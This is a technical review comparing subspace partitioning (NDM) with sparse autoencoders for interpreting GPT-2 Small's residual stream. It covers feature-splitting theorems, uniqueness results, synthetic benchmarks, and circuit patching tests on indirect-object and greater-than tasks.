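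Sampling also limits the estimate. In a 32-dimensional block that the data fill, searching twice as many activations shortens the nearest-neighbour distance by only about 2%, so the estimate can be good only if activations lie close to a set with far fewer dimensions than the block. In the ideal case for NDM, activations lie on a few lines, but then the continuous entropy is minus infinity. The logarithm would also give enormous weight to any two activations that nearly coincide. This may be why the logarithm did not help when Huang and Hahn tried it, though they do not give a reason. The best support for dropping it is that they measured a fall in estimated mutual information between blocks at four layers of GPT-2 Small.

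### Twenty-four subspaces and 24,576 latents

The residual stream of GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, so it can hold at most 24 orthogonal blocks of 32 or more dimensions. NDM ended with between 11 and 13. Even if every block were one-dimensional, there could be only 768. A dictionary has no such limit, because its directions need only be nearly orthogonal. Dalili and Mahdavi compare against a published SAE for GPT-2 Small that has 24,576 latents. Their own block-sparse dictionary has 4,096 six-dimensional subspaces, whereas exact orthogonality would allow only 128.

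These numbers can be reconciled if subspaces are variables and latents are the values those variables can take, which is how Huang and Hahn see them. Twenty-four variables with 1,024 possible values each would require 24,576 latents, one for each value, and together they could describe 2²⁴⁰ states. Huang and Hahn also equate their feature groups with the multi-dimensional features that Joshua Engels and colleagues proposed in 2024. Such a feature is independent of other features but cannot be separated into independent parts.

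In the simplest version of this reconciliation, each latent is one value of one variable, so at most one latent per subspace should be active on any token. GPT-2 Small would then have at most 11 to 13 active latents per token, but the published SAE has about 60. NDM's blocks may be too coarse, with several variables in each. Sixty orthogonal variables would have about 13 dimensions each, well below NDM's minimum of 32. The SAE may also use several latents for one value, or have latents that straddle subspaces. Only the last possibility would be a geometric disagreement between the two methods.

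The variables also need not have one latent per value. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so "previous token" alone has about twice as many possible values as this SAE has latents. The SAE must leave out some tokens, group them, or represent them with combinations of latents.

### How many directions a multi-dimensional feature needs

Feature splitting is the spread of one feature over several SAE latents. Dalili and Mahdavi ask when geometry alone makes it unavoidable. For a feature with a D-dimensional subspace, they count the directions a dictionary needs to reconstruct every activation of length t to within a distance ε, using at most k latents for each activation.

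If k is at least D, then D perpendicular directions are enough and the error is zero. If k is smaller, the number of directions m satisfies

$$m \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(D-k)/k}.$$

The constant C depends on D, k and how much of the sphere of radius t the feature occupies. The feature must occupy a solid patch of that sphere, not just scattered points, and ε must be small relative to the patch.

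The proof compares areas. Any k directions span a flat subspace, and the points of the sphere within ε of it form a thin band. Because the band is thin in D − k dimensions, its area is at most a constant times (ε/t)^(D−k). There are at most km^k ways to choose up to k directions from m. The resulting bands must cover the patch, so their total area is at least the area of the patch, and solving for m gives the bound.

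The simplest case is a circle with one active latent, where D = 2 and k = 1, so the exponent is 1. Suppose the error may be at most 10% of the activation's length. A point at angle φ from a line can be approximated on that line with a relative error of sin φ. With m evenly spaced lines, the worst point is π/(2m) radians from the nearest one, so sin(π/(2m)) must be at most 0.1, which requires 16 lines. If activations cannot be negative, each latent covers only half a line, and 32 latents are needed. For the full circle, the theorem's constant is about 1, so its bound is about 10, which is correct but loose. If two latents may be active, two perpendicular lines reconstruct the circle exactly. If activations also cannot be negative, three directions 120 degrees apart are enough.

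The number of lines needed grows quickly with dimension. By the same area comparison, an ordinary sphere (D = 3) needs at least 200 lines at 10% error, and a sphere in four dimensions needs at least 2,350. Allowing more active latents greatly reduces the number needed. For D = 16, the exponent is 15 with one active latent, 3 with four and 1 with eight.

This explains how a small subspace could produce hundreds of latents, but only for features that vary continuously, or whose values shift with context enough to fill the gaps between them. If each day of the week always has the same direction, the days occupy only seven points on a circle, and seven latents reconstruct them exactly, however small the permitted error. For a feature with a fixed set of values, the theorem gives no reason to expect more than one latent per value, which is also what the account of subspaces as variables predicts.

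The budget k is also the number of latents available for one feature, while real SAEs often have dozens active. Dalili and Mahdavi extend the result to activations with noise and other active features, but only if the total number of active latents is below D. An SAE with 60 active latents would therefore need a feature with more than 60 dimensions. The extended bound adds noise of size η and interference from other features to the permitted error, which becomes ε + η + μst. With ten active features and μ = 0.1, the interference term alone equals t, and the bound no longer applies. This makes the theorem much less convincing for a residual stream with many active features than for one feature in isolation.

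### What an L1 penalty favours

Even if a few directions suffice, training may select more. Dalili and Mahdavi show this for the L1 penalty. Take a circle of radius 1 and a dictionary with two perpendicular latents that span its plane. For an activation halfway between them, with a penalty weight λ of 0.1 and half the squared distance as the error term, the losses are:

| Latents used | Activation values | Error term | Penalty | Total |
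|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two perpendicular latents | 0.607 and 0.607 | 0.010 | 0.121 | 0.131 |
| One extra diagonal latent | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.090 | 0.095 |

The extra latent lowers the loss on this activation by 28% without expanding the dictionary's span. The loss falls because the diagonal of a square is shorter than two of its sides combined. More generally, if activations are spread uniformly over a sphere in D dimensions and λ is less than t/√D, any extra direction in the subspace lowers the average loss unless it repeats or reverses a basis direction. Spare copies of the basis directions don't stop the process, because an arbitrarily small rotation of a copy also lowers the loss.

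Dalili and Mahdavi note that their result does not cover top-k SAEs, which do not penalize the size of activation values. In the example, a top-k SAE with k = 2 reconstructs the activation exactly from the two perpendicular latents, so the diagonal latent brings no improvement for this feature. It might still help by freeing one of the two active slots for another feature, but no theorem here shows that training would take advantage of this. The L1 result also assumes the best possible activation values for each input, which a real encoder only approximates, and it ignores that in a dictionary of fixed width, an extra direction for one feature takes the place of a direction for another.

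Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, analyzes the L1 objective for very wide dictionaries. In this setting, splitting continues until every ray of data (every direction in which activations occur) has its own latent. The result requires at least N(N + 1)/2 latents for N activations, or about 500 billion for a million activations. Dorrell calls this setting unrealistic, so the result describes the endpoint of widening a dictionary, not any existing SAE. It still means that the number of latents for a continuous feature depends on the dictionary's width as well as on the model.

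### Splitting that has nothing to do with circles

A feature can split even if it is a single direction. Suppose the general feature "base64 text" (a way of writing data as letters and digits) and the more specific "ASCII in base64" are perpendicular, and the specific one never occurs without the general one. When both are present with strength 1, the L1 penalty is 2 if each has its own latent, but √2, or about 1.41, if one latent represents the combination. A dictionary with one latent for the combination and another for base64 text without ASCII therefore has a lower penalty. The general latent then fails to fire on ASCII in base64, even though the general feature is present, which is called absorption.

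Dorrell derives this from a condition that any optimal L1 dictionary must satisfy. The condition implies that a latent cannot be active *only* when another is active. The objective therefore causes hierarchies to split, so a split doesn't show that the model lacks the general feature.

The same condition is easier to meet for mutually exclusive categories, such as "mammal" and "fish". Their latents are stable if their directions are orthogonal, and stable at any angle if at least half the tokens have none of the categories. The values of an NDM variable are mutually exclusive, so in favourable cases an L1 dictionary can keep them as separate latents. The guarantee is weakest for a variable such as "previous token", which nearly always has a value and has far too many possible values for all their directions to be orthogonal.

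In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic about hierarchies. They predict that a general feature that splits in a medium-sized dictionary should return in a larger one. They trained top-k SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. With 512 latents, a latent for the prefix "a" fired on 96% of inputs with the prefix "ab". With 2,048, the matching latent fired on only 24% of them, and a separate "ab" latent fired on 87%. In larger dictionaries, a general "a" latent reappeared.

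This seems to contradict Dorrell, but the objectives differ. In a top-k SAE, a general and a specific latent take up two of the k places, whatever their activation values, and one general latent can then be used with many specific ones. Peng and colleagues also increased k from 32 in the smaller dictionaries to 128 in the two largest. When they used the higher k throughout, the temporary loss of the "a" latent disappeared, so they suspect that too small a k causes the splitting more than the dictionary's width does.

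Their results also suggest that SAE latents are not arbitrary. About 70% of the decoder directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for PCA. It is an open question whether the same holds in a residual stream, with one activation per token.

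### When the answer is unique

An assumption about geometry is much more useful if only one set of units satisfies it. Sparse dictionaries have had uniqueness guarantees for years. In 2015, for example, Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer gave conditions under which the data determine the dictionary and the activation values, apart from the order and scale of the latents. These older theorems assume a fixed dictionary size and a fixed number of active latents.

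Peng and colleagues compare dictionaries of different sizes. Suppose that every activation is an exact sum of at most K of M features, with non-negative strengths, and that no combination of up to 2K feature directions nearly cancels out. Suppose also that every set of K features occurs together, with strengths that vary enough to explore the whole space those features span. Exact reconstruction then requires at least K active latents on some inputs, and at least 2K if the dictionary has fewer than M latents. A dictionary with M latents that reconstructs the activations exactly with K active must match the true one, apart from the order of its latents.

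In practice, SAEs are too small to represent every feature, and training only approximately minimizes their loss. Peng and colleagues prove that such a dictionary still recovers the most common features if its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, its sparsity matches the true sparsity $K$, and no feature almost always occurs with another. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as $i^{-\alpha}$ with α > 1, the number recovered grows at least as fast as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$, where $m$ is the dictionary width. For α = 2, quadrupling the width doubles the guaranteed number. In their simulations, dictionaries recovered many more features than this lower bound.

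Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that even if all features are sparse and linear, an SAE can have zero reconstruction error without recovering any of them. For example, suppose two features point along the x and y axes and never occur together. The SAE has three latents, at 45, −45 and 135 degrees, and each latent's activation is the projection of the input onto its direction, or zero if the projection is negative. The first two latents reconstruct the x feature exactly, and the first and third reconstruct the y feature, but no latent points along either axis.

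The theorems are compatible because their conditions differ. Peng and colleagues do not rule out a larger dictionary that uses K latents, and Tang and colleagues find the problem when latents outnumber features. The true number of features is unknown, so nobody can tell whether a given SAE is too wide. Tang and colleagues also use an approximate loss in which features rarely occur together, whereas Peng and colleagues need every combination to occur. Tang and colleagues analyse reconstruction error without a sparsity penalty. In the example, an L1 penalty would be 1.41 per feature for the three slanted latents and 1 for the two correct ones, so sparsity would favour the correct latents.

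The uniqueness theorem for SAEs requires that every combination occurs, but if "previous token is John" and "previous token is Mary" are features, they can never be active together. The mutual exclusion that motivates NDM therefore violates this requirement. The theorem might still hold in a weaker form, but as it stands, one cannot use it to argue that an SAE has found the true values of NDM's variables.

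Independent subspaces also have uniqueness theorems. In 1994 Pierre Comon proved that a linear mixture of independent one-dimensional sources determines the sources, apart from order and scale, as long as at most one of them is normally distributed. Fabian Theis extended this to subspaces in 2006, showing that if none of the independent parts is normal, the space divides in only one way into independent subspaces that cannot be divided further, although the axes within each remain arbitrary. Normal sources are a problem because two of them with equal variance have the same joint distribution after any rotation.

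These theorems need exact independence, which language is unlikely to provide. For example, the topic of a text makes some next words much more probable. NDM's minimum block size is another obstacle. Suppose a model had six independent variables of 16 dimensions each. One could pair them into three blocks of 32 dimensions in 15 ways, and every pairing would have a total correlation of zero. Independence alone could not determine which pairing to use, and each one would group variables that don't belong together.

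Block-sparse dictionaries have a guarantee only for a simpler problem, in which the subspaces are already known and there is no noise. Dalili and Mahdavi note that a standard algorithm then always finds the active subspaces if s < ½(1 + 1/μ), where s is the number of active subspaces and μ is the largest overlap between any two subspaces. For μ = 0.1, that allows five active subspaces. One of their trained GPT-2 dictionaries had ten active at a time, and the median overlap between pairs of frequently used subspaces was 0.131. Even if no pair overlapped more than that, the condition would allow only four. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the dictionary may still work, but the theorem wouldn't explain why.

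### Representations that are not linear

All of these methods look for directions or flat subspaces, but a network may use neither. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Róbert Csordás, Christopher Potts and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of tokens. The smallest networks stored each token's position in the magnitude of its vector. For example, "a, b" might be a large vector for a plus a vector for b one tenth as long, and "b, a" would swap the lengths. Both positions then use the same directions, so no subspace contains the first token without the second.

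An SAE could have latents for a and b here, with their order encoded in the activation values. A partition could not separate the two positions. Interpreting its subspaces by the angle between activations would also discard some of the relevant information. Huang and Hahn cite this work as a possible exception to the linear assumption behind their use of angles. MFA could assign the two orders to different regions, but the number of regions needed would grow rapidly with sequence length.

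Larger recurrent networks in the same experiments did use linear representations, and none of the networks was a transformer. The result is therefore a counterexample to the claim that networks *always* represent features linearly, but only weak evidence about the residual stream of a language model. Curved features, such as points along a helix, are a milder departure from linearity. A subspace with enough dimensions can contain the whole curve, but finding a position along it requires combining several coordinates.

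## Tests on synthetic data with known features

Nobody has a list of the features in GPT-2, so researchers can't check a partition or a dictionary of GPT-2 against the truth. They can do this only with synthetic data, where they make up the features, mix them into activations, and give the method just the activations. Synthetic data can also be used to test the scores that people compute for SAEs on real models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses them to check whether these scores go up when an SAE recovers more of the true features.

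### Two groups of features in twelve dimensions

To get activations with known features, Huang and Hahn trained the same kind of tiny network as *Toy Models of Superposition*. It compresses a list of feature strengths x into a shorter vector h, and then tries to rebuild the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and each column of W is the direction of one feature. There are 40 features in two groups of 20, and h has 12 dimensions. In each sample, each group has a 25% chance of being inactive. Otherwise, one randomly chosen feature in the group gets a strength between 0 and 1. Features in the same group therefore never occur together, and the two groups vary independently.

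The network was trained only to reconstruct x, with no term in the objective for orthogonality. It still stored the two groups in orthogonal five-dimensional subspaces, with each group's 20 directions overlapping inside its subspace. The network left 5.9% of the variance unexplained. These results are good evidence that mutual exclusion lets features share dimensions, at least in a network this simple.

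NDM then had to find the two subspaces from h alone, without W or x. It started with six two-dimensional blocks and ended with two six-dimensional ones. Multiplying W by the learned rotation shows which features have a component in which block, and the two groups were separated almost perfectly, with one block for each. The groups take up only ten of the twelve dimensions, so each block has one spare dimension. NDM could not have produced two five-dimensional blocks because it started from two-dimensional ones. As expected, the mean nearest-neighbour distance, measured with a search over 1,024 activations, fell from 0.011 early in training, when blocks still mixed the groups, to 0.004 when they no longer did.

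A second network stored four groups, of 5, 15, 5 and 15 features, in 12 dimensions. The mutual information between blocks, divided by the number of dimensions, was 0.55 for one pair, 0.49 for another, and below 0.03 for all others. Merging those two pairs gives the correct partition, with two four-dimensional and two two-dimensional subspaces, and any threshold between 0.03 and 0.49 would have led to the same mergers. The values for GPT-2 Small have no such gap, so the number of subspaces there depends on the threshold.

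The search size that worked in the toy models also doesn't carry over to GPT-2. In the toy models, NDM looked for each activation's nearest neighbour among only three others. Huang and Hahn found this small search crucial but didn't know why. In GPT-2, searching among more activations usually helped.

### Where the groups run together

Huang and Hahn varied the groups, the number of dimensions and how often a group is silent. They then ran NDM on four of the resulting networks:

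| Group sizes | Dimensions | Time a group is silent | Variance unexplained | How the network stores the groups | NDM partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | 12 | 25% | 5.9% | Orthogonal | Correct |
| 20, 20 | 12 | 75% | 3.5% | Less orthogonal | Not reported |
| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 10 | 25% | 16.6% | Two groups share space | Not reported |
| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 12 | 25% | 6.6% | Orthogonal | Correct |
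| 80, 80 | 32 | 25% | 2.5% | Orthogonal | Close |
| 40, 80, 120, 160 | 64 | 25% | 3.3% | Orthogonal | Close |

When each group is silent 25% of the time, both are active in 56% of samples, but when each is silent 75% of the time, both are active in only 6%. Overlap between the groups then hurts the network less, and their directions are no longer quite orthogonal. In a language model, a variable such as "previous token" has a value nearly everywhere, but one that applies only inside code or legal text is silent almost all the time, so the model gains much less from giving it an orthogonal subspace of its own.

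With only ten dimensions for four groups, the two groups of 15 share space. Each of their features is active in 5% of samples, against 15% for features in the groups of five, so confusing them adds less to the loss. A large model that has to track more variables than it has room for might also represent some of them in shared space, which would leave NDM with no clean partition to find.

Huang and Hahn ran NDM only on networks whose groups were clearly orthogonal, so they did not test the two most interesting rows of the table. Even with clear groups, the partitions for 160 and 400 features were imperfect. The mutual-information estimates usually worked well, but the rotation got stuck, and re-mixing pairs of blocks became less effective as the number of features and dimensions grew. The problem is more serious than these small errors suggest, because a language model has far more than 400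 features and 64 dimensions.

The evidence for recovery consists of plots of the rotated feature directions, with no single score for how much of each group its block contains. The experiments show that NDM can find orthogonal groups, but they do not show that NDM is necessary, because they include no comparison with PCA or independent subspace analysis on these networks.

### How well SAEs recover known directions

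SAE researchers have run much larger synthetic tests, with worse results than one might expect. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 features with random directions. About 20 features were active in each sample, independently of one another. They set up the SAEs favorably, with 3,200 latents, one for each feature, and a target of 20 active latents.

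When all features were equally common, an SAE with the ordinary top-k rule recovered 99.9% of them, while three other designs recovered almost none. One of the three was BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activation values across a whole batch, so some samples can have more active latents than others. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The three designs still explained about 67% of the variance. With 20 latents to combine in only 100 dimensions, an SAE can approximate many activations using the wrong directions.

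Real features are not equally common, so Korznikov and colleagues also drew each feature's frequency from a range of about 3 in a million samples to 6 in 100. Top-k then recovered 43% of the features and the other designs 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. All four explained 71% of the variance, so the best dictionary could not be identified from reconstruction scores alone.

These features have no structure beyond their frequencies. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) adds correlations, hierarchies and mutual exclusion. Its standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. The hierarchy consists of 128 trees containing 10,880 of the features. In each tree, a specific feature can occur only if the more general one above it does, and at most one of the four branches under any feature can be active. The SAEs have 4,096 latents,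 on the assumption that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features.

The main score is an F1 score that treats each latent as a detector for the feature whose direction it matches best. It combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present). The best SAEs reached about 0.88. Logistic regression, a simple classifier that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained with the true labels for the 4,096 most common features, reached 0.974. The activations therefore contain information that a linear classifier can extract but the SAEs miss. The 0.88 is an average over latents, not the share of features that the SAE found. With 4,096 latents, at most a quarter of the features could have their own latent.

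Matryoshka SAEs did best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test. Their first few latents must be able to reconstruct the activation without the rest, which encourages those latents to represent general features. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, Matryoshka SAEs did far worse than ordinary top-k SAEs, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include. The ranking depends so much on how the researchers made the data that it is hard to recommend a design.

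In both tests, though, an SAE could reconstruct the data well and still recover the features poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before picking the next, had the best reconstruction in *SynthSAEBench* but recovered features poorly. Packing the same features into fewer dimensions improved their reconstruction but worsened their recovery. Stronger correlations between features had a similar but milder effect on SAEs in general, which explained more variance while their F1 scores fell slightly. This is probably because an SAE can save latents by using one for several features that tend to occur together.

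Some of the difficulty in recovering known features comes from the encoder rather than the dictionary. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tests SAEs on 16 synthetic datasets with 4 to 16 times as many features as dimensions. Re-optimising the activation values for each sample, with the dictionary fixed, brings them closer to the true values. But a better encoder can't correct wrong directions in the dictionary, and *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes from theory and simulations that SAEs generally fail to recover all features unless those features are extremely sparse.

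### Shapes instead of directions

In all of these benchmarks, each feature is a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on features that aren't single directions. Their synthetic features are circles, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments, with six versions of each, or 48 in total. Each shape lies in its own randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space, and all have a mean of zero and the same average size. Each activation is the sum of one random point from each of four random shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise. The SAEs have 512 latents and use a top-k rule, with k between 3 and 25.

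Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents acts as a coordinate system for the whole shape. If the shape's subspace has D dimensions, there must be a group G of at most D latents such that

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{j \in G} a_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every point } x \text{ on the shape.}$$

In shattering, each latent covers its own small region, and neighboring regions share almost no active latents. In dilution, many latents with overlapping regions fire at each point, and no group of D latents can account for the shape. For a circle, the latents would act like a pair of axes in compact capture, cover separate short arcs like the hours on a clock face in shattering, and cover many wide, overlapping arcs in dilution.

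The definition of compact capture is slightly too strict for these data. Every shape has its mean at the origin, so D latents with positive activation values cannot reach all of it. A circle, for example, lies in two dimensions but needs three latents. Bhalla and colleagues allow for this by scoring the SAE with n latents, where n goes up to D + 2. They select the n decoder directions that best explain a shape's true contribution to the activations, switch off all other latents, and measure how much of that contribution the SAE still reconstructs.

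The number of active latents, k, determines which outcome occurs. At low k, too few latents are active to give each shape a full set of coordinates, so the SAE shatters it. At intermediate k, the SAE comes closest to compact capture. At high k, redundant latents also activate, causing dilution, which Bhalla and colleagues also report for SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plainer account from Goodfire, the company behind the work, describes dilution as halfway between shattering and compact capture. This fits the degree to which points share latents, but dilution appears last as k rises.

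The best k is less clear. Bhalla and colleagues report that capture peaks near k = 4. This is odd, because four shapes have about 10.5 dimensions between them on average, and at k = 4 each shape gets only one active latent. One latent per point cannot provide coordinates for a circle. When they analyze which latents fire together, the groups are cleanest at a k of about 8 to 16, which fits the 10.5 dimensions much better. They also tested only one value below 4, so there is little evidence for a peak at 4. Nobody could set k this way for a language model anyway, because the number of active features and their dimensions are unknown.

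The analysis of joint firing matters for the comparison with subspaces because it offers a way to assemble subspaces from SAE latents. Bhalla and colleagues reduce each latent to on or off and fit an Ising model. The model assigns each pair of latents a coupling, which measures their tendency to fire together or exclude each other after accounting for how often each fires and for the influence of all the others. Couplings are positive between latents that jointly capture a shape, negative between latents that shatter it, and mixed under dilution. A clustering algorithm then groups latents with strong couplings of either sign.

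On the synthetic data, these groups matched the true shapes, and decoding from one group at a time reproduced the shapes' geometry. So an SAE that has split a feature into many latents may still contain enough information to reconstruct it. Grouping worked best at intermediate k, because the groups were faint at low k and single shapes broke into several groups at high k.

### A test that both methods could take

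No published experiment appears to run NDM and an SAE on the same synthetic data. Comparing existing results is no substitute, because each dataset's design favours or handicaps the method tested on it. Huang and Hahn test NDM on features in exclusive, independent groups. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso test SAEs on features that are single directions, while Bhalla and colleagues test them on shapes that single directions describe badly.

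A method's failure on favourable data is more informative than its success. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue from their own benchmark that an SAE that cannot recover linear features when all features are linear has little hope in a language model. However, they go too far in concluding that the bottleneck is the SAEs and not the assumption of linear features. Their results show that SAEs would have a problem even if that assumption were true, and it may also be false. Similarly, NDM needed to succeed on synthetic data with orthogonal groups, but its success is weak evidence that a language model has such groups.

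The existing datasets would need changes to make a fair joint test. *SynthSAEBench* has too few dimensions for NDM to separate its 2,688 sets of four mutually exclusive features. The features' directions are random, so giving each set its own subspace would take 10,752 dimensions, and there are only 768. The shapes from Bhalla and colleagues are more promising because their subspaces total 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space, which leaves room for them all to be orthogonal. However, they are randomly oriented and overlap somewhat, so NDM cannot recover them exactly. Independent subspace analysis might do better because it can first undo a non-orthogonal mixture.

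One could generate the shapes twice, once in orthogonal subspaces and once in random ones, and then gradually add more shapes than the space can hold. The same test could be run on exclusive groups of single directions, varying how often a group is inactive and how strongly the groups depend on each other. NDM should do best at one end of this range, and it would be useful to measure how quickly its performance drops toward the other end.

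The methods would also need a common score. For subspaces, one can measure what share of a true subspace lies inside the one a method found. If P and Q are the projections onto the true and the found subspace, and the true one has D dimensions, this share is

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(PQ)}{D}.$$

A random subspace with q of the d dimensions scores q/d on average. That is 50% for a six-dimensional block in the twelve-dimensional toy model, so a poor partition can score fairly well in a small model, and scores should be reported with their chance level. Getting subspaces from an SAE would require grouping its latents without using the true features, for instance by their couplings. NDM finds the subspace of a group but not the directions inside it, so it would have the opposite problem if the score measured individual features. Both methods would have to choose their settings without the true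 answer, whereas Korznikov and colleagues set up their SAEs using the known number of features.

NDM might not outperform an SAE even on Huang and Hahn's own data. At most two of their 40 features are active at once, so a top-k SAE with 40 latents and k = 2 might learn all 40 directions. The groups would then be easy to identify, because any two features from different groups occur together about 1,400 times per million samples, and two features from the same group never do. With a grouping step, the SAE would recover both the variables and their values, while NDM recovers only the variables. SAE training might not find those directions, given how often it failed on Korznikov and colleagues' data, but the experiment would take little compute.

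## Interventions in real language models

GPT-2's true features are unknown, but for a few narrow tasks researchers have traced the model's circuit, meaning the components that perform the task and the information that passes between them. If a circuit carries the previous token at a certain layer, swapping the subspace that encodes that token should change the model's answer, and swapping any other should have little effect. Huang and Hahn ran five such tests on GPT-2 Small and included subspaces derived from an SAE as a baseline. This is the most direct comparison available between the two ways of dividing activations.

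### Two circuits and five tests

Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the first circuit in 2022. It completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" by finding the repeated name and avoiding it. Early attention heads copy each name to the token after it. At the second "John", later heads attend to the token after the first "John" and pick up whether that name came first or second in the opening clause. Further heads pass the name and its position to the last token. The final heads use both to ignore "John" and copy "Mary".

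The second circuit, which Michael Hanna and colleagues described in 2023, handles sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Attention heads move "32" to the last token, and later layers raise the probability of numbers above 32.

| Test | Place of the swap | Altered sentence | Information that should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After the fifth layer, at the tokens that follow the two names | "When John and Mary went …, John gave" | Previous token |
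| 2 | After the seventh layer, at the second "John" | The same | Position of the repeated name |
| 3 | After the ninth layer, at the last token | The same | Position of the repeated name |
| 4 | After the ninth layer, at the last token | "When John and Mary went …, Mary gave" | The repeated name itself |
| 5 | After the tenth layer, at the last token | "1701" in place of "1732" | Last two digits of the year |

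At each of these places, the heads that gather the information have already run and the heads that use it have not. A swap one layer too early might have no effect, even in the right subspace, because a later head could write the original information back. A swap one layer too late would not affect the heads that had already read the original information.

In the first four tests, the patching effect is the drop in the logit difference, which is the model's raw score (logit) for "Mary" as the next token minus its score for "John". In the fifth test, the effect is the drop in the total probability of valid years. Huang and Hahn average each effect over 1,000 sentences with random names or years and varied wording.

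### Measuring concentration

If one subspace holds the information, nearly all the effect should come from swapping that subspace. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, summarises how close a partition comes to this. For S subspaces with effects Δ₁, …, Δ_S, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\lvert\Delta_i-\Delta_j\rvert}{2S\sum_{i=1}^{S}\Delta_i}.$$

In test 5, NDM's partition has 13 subspaces. Swapping one of the 64-dimensional subspaces lowers the probability of a valid year by 29.7 percentage points. Swapping a 128-dimensional subspace lowers it by 5.4 points, and swapping any one of the other eleven lowers it by between 0.3 and 1.9 points. The effects add up to 45.0, and the absolute differences between effects, over all ordered pairs, add up to about 841. The Gini coefficient is therefore 841/(2 × 13 × 45.0), or 0.72.

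This plain score can be high just because a partition's subspaces have very different sizes. Without rotation, for example, one 128-dimensional block of GPT-2's coordinates had an effect of 0.39 in test 1, and a 32-dimensional block had an effect of 0.07. The unequal blocks gave a score of 0.33, even though the information was spread almost evenly over the coordinates. Huang and Hahn therefore calculate a second score after dividing each effect by the subspace's number of dimensions. For the unrotated blocks, this score is only 0.05.

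Dividing by dimensions can also be misleading, because PCA can concentrate most of the variance, and with it information of every kind, in a few dimensions. The third score divides each effect by the subspace's total variance instead. For NDM in test 5, the score per dimension is 0.67 and the score per unit of variance is 0.78. The most important subspace accounts for two thirds of the summed effect but has only 8% of the dimensions and under 4% of the variance, so neither its size nor its variance can explain the result.

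After looking at several sets of effects, Huang and Hahn decided that a score above 0.6 shows satisfactory concentration. However, none of the three scores measures whether different information is in *different* subspaces. Tests 3 and 4 swap parts of the same activation, and a partition that kept the name and its position together in one subspace could score well on both.

### NDM against clustered SAE latents

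An SAE does not show which latents exclude each other, so Huang and Hahn group the latents with a clustering method adapted from Joshua Engels and colleagues, build subspaces from the groups, and compare NDM with these whole subspaces.

The method first groups latents whose directions have a high cosine similarity. For each group in turn, the SAE reconstructs a sample of activations using only the latents in that group. These partial reconstructions form the columns of a matrix X. If the columns of C are the perpendicular unit directions chosen for earlier groups, the next step removes whatever X has in common with them:

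$$\hat{X} = X - CC^{\top}X.$$

A singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA, then finds the main directions of what is left. The directions whose singular values exceed a set fraction of the largest form the new subspace. The process continues until the subspaces fill all 768 dimensions or the groups run out. If the groups run out first, the remaining directions complete the rotation.

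Averaged over the five tests and three scores, NDM reaches 0.71 and the SAE-based partition 0.56. PCA scores 0.38 if the smallest subspaces get the directions with the most variance, and 0.32 if the largest do. A random rotation and the unrotated coordinates both score 0.21. The PCA, random and unrotated baselines use the same block sizes as NDM, so for them the only difference is the rotation. The individual scores show where the SAE partition falls behind:

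| Test | NDM, plain | NDM, per dimension | NDM, per variance | SAE, plain | SAE, per dimension | SAE, per variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

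On the plain score, the two methods are nearly tied, and the SAE partition scores higher than NDM on tests 3 and 4. NDM's lead comes almost entirely from the normalised scores, so it matters whether the normalisation is fair.

A larger subspace captures more of any effect, and the SAE partition's subspaces are larger than NDM's. The SAE partition has seven to nine subspaces per layer, averaging 85 to 110 dimensions, while NDM has 11 to 13, averaging 59 to 70. In test 4, dividing by the number of dimensions lowers the SAE partition's score from 0.74 to 0.31, as one would expect if a very large subspace held the name along with much other information.

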